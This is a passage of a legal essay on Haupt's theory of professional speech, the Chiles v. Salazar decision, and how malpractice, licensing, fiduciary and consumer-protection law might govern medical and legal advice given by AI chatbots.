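The best answer to their warning is that the majority distinguished a general ban from a malpractice suit. *Chiles v. Salazar*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, concludes that the decision appears to leave intact malpractice liability, as well as professional discipline in individual cases where therapy harms a patient. A patient who sues must prove that the therapist's advice was incompetent in her case and that it injured her. Colorado's ban applied to every minor and required no proof that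 a particular conversation had done harm. Under the First Amendment, courts generally accept compensation for a specific injury more readily than a broad rule enforced by the government.

Gorsuch could very likely still sue over his will. That makes Haupt and Post's immediate warning look overstated, but it doesn't answer their objection to the majority's reasoning. Malpractice courts still have to prefer one professional opinion to another, and requiring proof of injury doesn't make that choice neutral. The majority can separate the two kinds of law in practice, but it doesn't fully explain why viewpoint matters so much in one and so little in the other. Discipline is more uncertain, particularly when a licensing board acts before anyone can show harm.

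Some defenders of the decision accept that it will protect bad advice. *Doctors Can’t Be Made to Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door*, a Bloomberg Law opinion piece that the libertarian Pacific Legal Foundation republished, argues that states may require surgeons to wash their hands but may not forbid doctors to recommend a treatment that departs from the prevailing view. It concedes that some professionals will probably say dangerous things, but considers this a smaller risk than letting officials decide what is true.

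That July, Haupt brought her criticism to a medical audience in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, writing with Nicole Huberfeld of Boston University. According to Northeastern Law's *Erosion of Professional Medical Standards by the Supreme Court*, they argued that recent decisions may shield people who provide substandard or even unlicensed care. The concern about substandard care follows fairly directly from the Chiles decision, at least for care that consists of talking. Extending it to unlicensed care is more speculative, because Chiles had a license and did not challenge the requirement to hold one.

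### What courts and states have done since

Lower courts have begun to apply Chiles to other conversion therapy laws. In July 2026 the Eighth Circuit reversed a ruling against two counselors who were challenging ordinances in Kansas City and the surrounding county (Gryboski, 2026, *Appeals court overturns ruling in favor of 'conversion therapy' ban*). In August a federal judge partly revived a therapist's challenge to Washington's ban (Law360, *Case Challenging Ban On 'Conversion Therapy' Reopened*), which the Ninth Circuit had upheld four years earlier. That month The Catholic Herald's *Michigan court blocks enforcement of state's ‘conversion therapy’ ban* reported that a ruling had ended Michigan's enforcement of its restrictions on talk therapy.

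These cases resemble Chiles too closely to test Haupt and Post's larger prediction. A dispute about licensing or ordinary professional advice would be a better test. Ryan Crownholm, whose company draws site plans for property owners, challenged the way California applied its surveying rules to him. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case on April 20, three weeks after Chiles. Crownholm (2026), in *Petition for Rehearing*, argued that the lower court had classified his speech as conduct by relying on a precedent that Chiles disapproved. Declining to hear a case does not decide who was right, so the Court's refusal tells us little about how far the justices will extend Chiles.

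Colorado may still be able to defend its law. *Notice & Comment* suggests that the state could emphasize the vulnerability of minors, which neither Gorsuch nor Kagan gave much weight. It could also point out that the law lets counselors explore a minor's identity without steering toward a particular result. The second argument is difficult to reconcile with the law's exception for assisting a gender transition, and either would be hard to win under strict scrutiny.

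Other states are starting to rewrite their laws, according to Ex-Gay Watch's *Study Tracks Shift in State Conversion Therapy Laws After Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). One alternative is to rely more on malpractice suits, and Notice & Comment describes bills in at least two states that would make it easier for former patients to prove that conversion therapy caused their injuries. A Maryland proposal would add a surcharge to the insurance premiums of providers who offer the therapy and use the money to compensate patients.

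Malpractice suits would still hold therapists to their profession's standard, as Haupt wants, but they are an uncertain substitute for a ban. A therapist could argue that she belongs to a respectable minority within her profession, and a patient would have to show that the therapy, not earlier distress, caused the harm. States might also require therapists to tell patients about the professional consensus before treatment begins. NIFLA gives some support for this because the Court treated informed consent as part of regulating medical practice. Haupt's theory would allow such a warning if it accurately conveyed what the profession knows, but after Chiles a state would have to persuade a court that the warning is part of treatment even when the treatment is only talk.

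## How did professional speech lead her to AI advice?

Haupt's theory explains why courts hold professionals to their profession's knowledge. By 2018, companies were selling software that gave advice like a professional's but didn't belong to any profession. HealthTap, a telehealth company, had connected a triage app called "Dr. A.I." to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and IBM was promoting its Watson computer as an adviser on cancer treatment. That October, Haupt followed her Data & Society piece with a post on Balkinization, Jack Balkin's blog, and in 2019 developed the two into longer articles. *Artificial Professional Advice* focuses on medicine, while *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* also covers lawyers and other professionals.

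### Starting from the relationship

In both articles, Haupt argued that lawmakers should start from the relationship between professional and client, and the rules that already govern it, before writing new rules for the technology. She took the idea partly from Balkin, who wrote that in most cases "the problem isn't the robots; it's the humans". Balkin retold the legend of the Golem of Prague, a clay creature that a sixteenth-century rabbi made to protect the Jewish community. Nothing goes wrong in the story, because the rabbi who commands the golem is righteous. Haupt asked the corresponding questions about medical software, namely who uses it to advise whom, and what the adviser owes the patient.

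This approach let Haupt sort technologies by how much they change the relationship. Telemedicine changes it little, since the doctor and patient still talk to each other. WebMD makes medical information easier to find, but a reader still needs someone to apply it to her case. When software compares a patient's data with published guidelines, the doctor can reject a recommendation after looking up the reason for it. Machine learning is harder to fit into this approach because it can produce recommendations that nobody can fully explain. Doctors may also trust it too much. Haupt cited research in which expert radiologists who relied on detection software became more likely to miss certain cancers.

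Haupt thought the greatest challenge would come from machine learning that advises patients directly. A website may list several possible diagnoses, but someone who asks Alexa may take the first answer as the correct one. Dr. A.I. came with a disclaimer that it was "not a doctor", but she expected people to consult it anyway.

In 2019, Haupt assumed that AI would not entirely replace human doctors "for now", so the professional in her analysis was still a person whom the state could license and a patient could sue. This made her framework easy to apply to software that doctors use. But it left the case she considered hardest mostly unsolved, because when a patient asks Alexa about a rash, there is no professional for the law to hold responsible.

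### The access points

Haupt uses the term "regulatory access points" for the places where law can act on the quality of advice. At each one, she asked what interest the existing rule protects and whether the rule still protects it when AI helps give the advice.

Haupt thought existing licensing law was mostly adequate when a licensed doctor supervises the software, though she pointed out that supervision does little good if the doctor doesn't understand the technology. When AI advises people without supervision, for example where no human expert is available, she thought the system itself should need a license before giving advice. She did not work out how a state would examine software or whether an update would require a new license.

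Haupt found existing law on professional discipline the least suitable for AI. A doctor may change her behavior because a board threatens her license, but a machine learning system will not. A board could discipline the programmers instead, but this makes less sense when the system's mistakes come from what it learned rather than from their code. Haupt would therefore concentrate on the professionals who use AI. The American Bar Association's model rules already tell lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology and to exercise independent judgment, and she thought such duties needed updating for AI. This is a sensible way to deal with a lawyer who relies on software blindly, but it doesn't help someone who has no lawyer. Haupt may also have given up on disciplining the software too early, since a regulator can order the developer to retrain it or take it off the market.

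Haupt applied her theory of professional speech to AI almost unchanged, protecting good advice but not bad. Under this approach, a state could not distort accurate advice merely because a machine produced it. This avoids the question of whether machines have free speech rights, because patients have the same interest in accurate advice whatever its source. The approach also depends on a category of professional speech that the Supreme Court again declined to recognize in Chiles.

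Her discussion of fiduciary duties builds on Balkin's idea of the information fiduciary. Balkin acknowledged that a company holding people's data would owe them less than a doctor owes a patient. Haupt argued that a company providing a professional service should owe everything a professional would. Her example was Talkspace, an app that connects users with therapists by text or video. If Talkspace is your therapist, she wrote, its duties as a therapist and its duties as a holder of your data should "overlap entirely". She was right, because a company could keep a patient's secrets perfectly and still give him careless advice. Her rule is harder to apply to a general chatbot that answers medical questions among many other requests, since its developer can deny that it offers a professional service.

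Haupt was fairly confident that malpractice law could adapt, because courts have dealt with new technologies many times. She suggested that as software becomes more independent, courts might turn to product liability, the law of defective products. Depending on the version of the rule, they would consider whether the product was as safe as consumers expect or whether its risks outweighed its usefulness. She was also less worried than many scholars about opaque software. Doctors already use treatments that nobody can fully explain, and a doctor who follows the profession's custom has a defense if such a treatment fails.

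Haupt was more tentative about informed consent. She raised the possibility of a special rule for AI, but quoted the legal scholar Nicholson Price's doubt that patients would find a system's opacity relevant to their decisions. She preferred the professions' existing ethics codes to new codes of AI ethics, mainly because professions can enforce theirs. She again assumed that a professional would be using the software.

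### State law or a federal agency

Other scholars had proposed a federal agency for AI, including one modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Haupt thought such proposals made sense for regulating AI development in general, but she preferred state law for professional advice because states already license professionals and their courts decide most malpractice cases. Judging medical advice also requires knowledge of medicine, in addition to the technical expertise that advocates of a federal agency had stressed. She called her approach sector-specific, meaning that the rules would depend on the field in which people use AI, though she wanted a similar approach for all the advising professions.

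Haupt answered the objection that fifty states may produce fifty sets of rules by pointing out that state law has dealt with this before. Courts once compared doctors with others in the same locality but gradually adopted a national standard, and states now share much of the bar exam while still licensing their own lawyers. These examples show that states can agree on what competence means, but not that a company could easily obtain fifty licenses. Elizabeth Brokamp needed a New York license to counsel New Yorkers by video, and under the same rule a licensed chatbot would need one from every state where it had users.

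The problem has become more serious since 2019. Chambers and Partners' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) describes a "collision" between federal deregulation and a growing number of state rules. Haupt's argument for state malpractice law still holds up fairly well, because courts can apply different states' laws to the same product after someone is hurt. Her suggestion to license unsupervised systems in advance is better suited to a national regulator.

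### Chatbots make the hard case common

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By January 2026, according to Columbia University's *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'*, more than 40 million people a day were asking it about health. That month OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which invites users to upload their medical records. Taking medical advice directly from a machine, the hardest case Haupt considered in 2019, had become ordinary.

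Haupt responded in three short JAMA articles written with Mason Marks, who has degrees in medicine and law. "AI-Generated Medical Advice—GPT and Beyond" (2023) surveyed the medical uses of GPT, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. It considered whether new regulation was needed to reduce the risks to patients and clinicians, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Haupts' "AI-generated Medical Advice—GPT and Beyond" Published in JAMA*.

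In *AI in Medicine*, a June 2023 post, Chun reported Haupt's suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could treat bad AI advice as an unfair or deceptive business practice. Haupt also thought the FDA could act if software made false medical claims. Chun doubted that the FDA could do much, because whether a product is legally a medical device depends on its intended use, and OpenAI had been careful to deny any medical purpose. Haupt's suggestions mark a change of emphasis from 2019. Much of state professional law has nobody to regulate when no professional is present, and she turned to federal agencies that can act against companies.

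Her second article with Marks, also from 2023, dealt with HIPAA, the main American law on the privacy of medical records. The law binds doctors, hospitals and insurers but generally not a company whose chatbot answers consumers' questions. Marks and Haupt argued that trying to make chatbots comply with HIPAA was a mistake, because compliance would not ensure privacy. For example, HIPAA allows companies to share data once they have removed identifying details, but others can often work out whose data it is. According to Haupt's CV, the World Health Organization cited the article in its 2024 guidance on large AI models in health, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*.

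In *Asking the Right Questions* (2024), Haupt connected the privacy problem with her earlier work. A doctor who consults a chatbot still owes her patient confidentiality because of their relationship, but a patient who confides in a consumer chatbot has no such protection. Haupt therefore called reliance on the chatbot's confidentiality "certainly misplaced" and reliance on its advice "a mixed bag". Mayo Clinic Platform cites an estimate that a third of American adults use AI for health advice and that about 40% of those users have uploaded personal medical information.

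Haupt's proposed solution draws on *The Privacy Fallacy*, a book by the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, who would make companies liable for harmful uses of data even when they had followed the rules and obtained consent. She cited a 2019 study which found that 29 of 36 popular apps for depression and quitting smoking sent data to services run by Facebook or Google, but only 12 disclosed this in their privacy policies. In the abstract of her 2026 article, *A Roadmap Out of Health Law's Privacy Fallacy for the AI Age*, Haupt extends the argument to companies that infer people's health from their online behavior. She wants the law to consider trust, unequal power and the real consequences of using data. Her criticism of HIPAA is convincing, but a court would still have to decide what a patient has lost if a company infers that she is depressed and nobody has yet used the inference against her.

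The third JAMA article, from 2024, was about FTC regulation of AI-generated medical disinformation. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI. According to Hall Render's *FTC Proposes Section 5 Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the agency considers the "net impression" that a product makes on consumers, including its design and marketing, so an accurate disclosure may not be enough. The same principle could help against a chatbot that displays a notice saying it doesn't provide medical appointments but then conducts something very similar to one. But consumer protection law mainly addresses whether a company misled its customers or treated them unfairly. A company might satisfy the FTC by disclosing that its chatbot's advice is mediocre, but a similar disclosure wouldn't protect a doctor from a malpractice suit.

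Haupt returned to the problem of trust in *Misplaced Trust in Artificial Professional Advice*, forthcoming in 2026 in a Boston University law journal. Its abstract starts with the knowledge that professionals have and clients lack, as her theory did in 2016.

### One wrong answer about a drug

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a mistake that is a good test of Haupt's framework. Researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could safely take Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment, with verapamil, a drug for high blood pressure. ChatGPT reported no interaction, but one ingredient of Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, and the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. The study dates from 2024, and newer models may well answer correctly, but any system will sometimes be wrong. Haupt has not analyzed this case, so the discussion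 below applies her framework to it.

In the first case, a doctor asks the chatbot the question and passes its answer on to her patient. Existing law handles this well. Any prescriber should recognize the danger, so she is in the same position as the doctor who recommends ivermectin to her own patient, and it makes little difference that the mistake began with a chatbot.

Suppose the patient asks the chatbot at home and takes both drugs. A medical board has no doctor to discipline, and no profession's code of ethics binds the company. A state might accuse the company of practicing medicine without a license. A similar claim about legal advice is already in court. According to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, a life insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT practiced law by helping a claimant draft more than 40 filings.

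The speech question is more difficult because this patient has no professional relationship with anyone in the conversation. The answer contradicts medical knowledge, so Haupt's theory would leave it unprotected if it counted as professional advice. The patient's case may depend on whether a court treats the answer as professional advice, a defective product or something closer to a mistake in a book.

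Haupt wanted more than Balkin's information fiduciary because a company that only owed duties concerning the patient's data could satisfy them by keeping his question confidential, even though its answer put him in the hospital. Under a professional's duty of care, the company would also have to answer competently.

Informed consent does little to protect someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice, since no doctor has explained the risks and the chatbot probably hasn't either. eMarketer reported on a study in which 26% of AI answers to medical questions carried a warning in 2022 but only 1% did in 2025.

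The patient would probably rely on product liability rather than malpractice. In May 2025 a federal court allowed claims that a chatbot made by Character Technologies was defectively designed, though the parties settled before an appeals court could review the decision. Etkin and Joralemon add that drug companies can generally satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, but the developer could not easily use this defense because there is no doctor to warn. They think the developer faces a real risk of liability, but that the legal theory is unsettled.

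They also suggest bringing a doctor back into the case by having doctors ask patients whether they have used a chatbot for medication advice. Courts might eventually treat a failure to ask as malpractice. This fits Haupt's approach well, since the doctor would catch the chatbot's mistake through the relationship with the patient. But it would help only those who see a doctor in time. In a 2024 survey that Etkin and Joralemon cite, nearly a third of the people who used ChatGPT for health information had changed their medications because of it.

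### Is the profession still the right standard?

The Paxlovid case is easy in one respect, because doctors know the right answer. Haupt's framework is harder to apply when the AI is more accurate than doctors. If courts judge AI by what doctors customarily do, a developer might escape liability for an avoidable mistake because most doctors would have made it too, and a doctor who followed an unusual but correct recommendation might be liable for departing from custom. Haupt raised this problem in 2019, when software was already outperforming individual clinicians at interpreting many kinds of medical images, but she did not resolve it. She pointed out that courts have sometimes required people to adopt better technology before it became customary, as in a 1932 decision about tugboats without working radios.

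American malpractice law has since moved in a direction that makes the objection less serious. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements of the law, which courts often follow but do not have to. Its members approved a draft on medical malpractice in 2024, according to its *Restatement of the Law Third*. Section 5 of the draft adopts the standard of a "reasonable physician". Custom informs this standard but does not determine it, according to UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.1*. Juries can therefore sometimes reject a customary practice as out of date, according to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, published in JAMA. A comment on Section 5 cites "Artificial Professional Advice", according to Haupt's CV.

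A more flexible standard solves only part of the problem. In Haupt's theory, advice is good because a profession can defend it by shared methods, but an opaque system may give better answers than doctors without giving reasons they can examine. Her point about unexplained treatments offers a partial solution. Doctors accept some drugs because trials show they work, even if nobody knows exactly why, and they could test AI advice in the same way. The profession would still set the standard, but more by measuring results than by judging the advice itself.

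### Other ways to regulate AI advice

One alternative is to treat health chatbots as products that need approval. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, published in 2025, recommends adapting approval rules to the strengths of language models while using existing law to remove clearly unsafe tools. Approval could catch a dangerous drug error before millions of patients see it, which a malpractice suit can't do. But according to Etkin and Joralemon, the FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software still depends on clinicians supervising the software, so it shares the limitation of Haupt's 2019 framework. The FDA also has no authority over a chatbot that drafts wills, whereas Haupt's approach covers lawyers as well as doctors.

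The legal scholar Jane Bambauer has asked whether the law should treat medical AI as a doctor or a device. According to The Regulatory Review's *Doctors or Devices?*, she worries that companies might use their relationship with patients to promote their own products, and might avoid looking for signs that a patient endangers other people because customers want confidentiality. The professional duties Haupt describes would address the conflict of interest, since a fiduciary must put the patient's interests first. They help less with danger to others, because loyalty to the patient contributes to the problem.

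The strongest challenge to strict rules comes from people who want easier access to AI advice. R Street Institute's *Overcoming Paternalistic Barriers to Personalized Medicine in the AI Age* argues that AI costs less than a doctor and avoids human failings such as distraction, and it raises free speech objections to regulation. Its claims about accuracy need some qualification, because AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that a study in Nature Medicine found significant limitations in how ChatGPT Health directed patients with acute problems to the right level of care. The argument about access is harder to answer, because Haupt's framework compares a chatbot with a competent doctor, and some patients can't afford a doctor or get an appointment. A rule that took a mediocre chatbot away from them could leave them with no advice.
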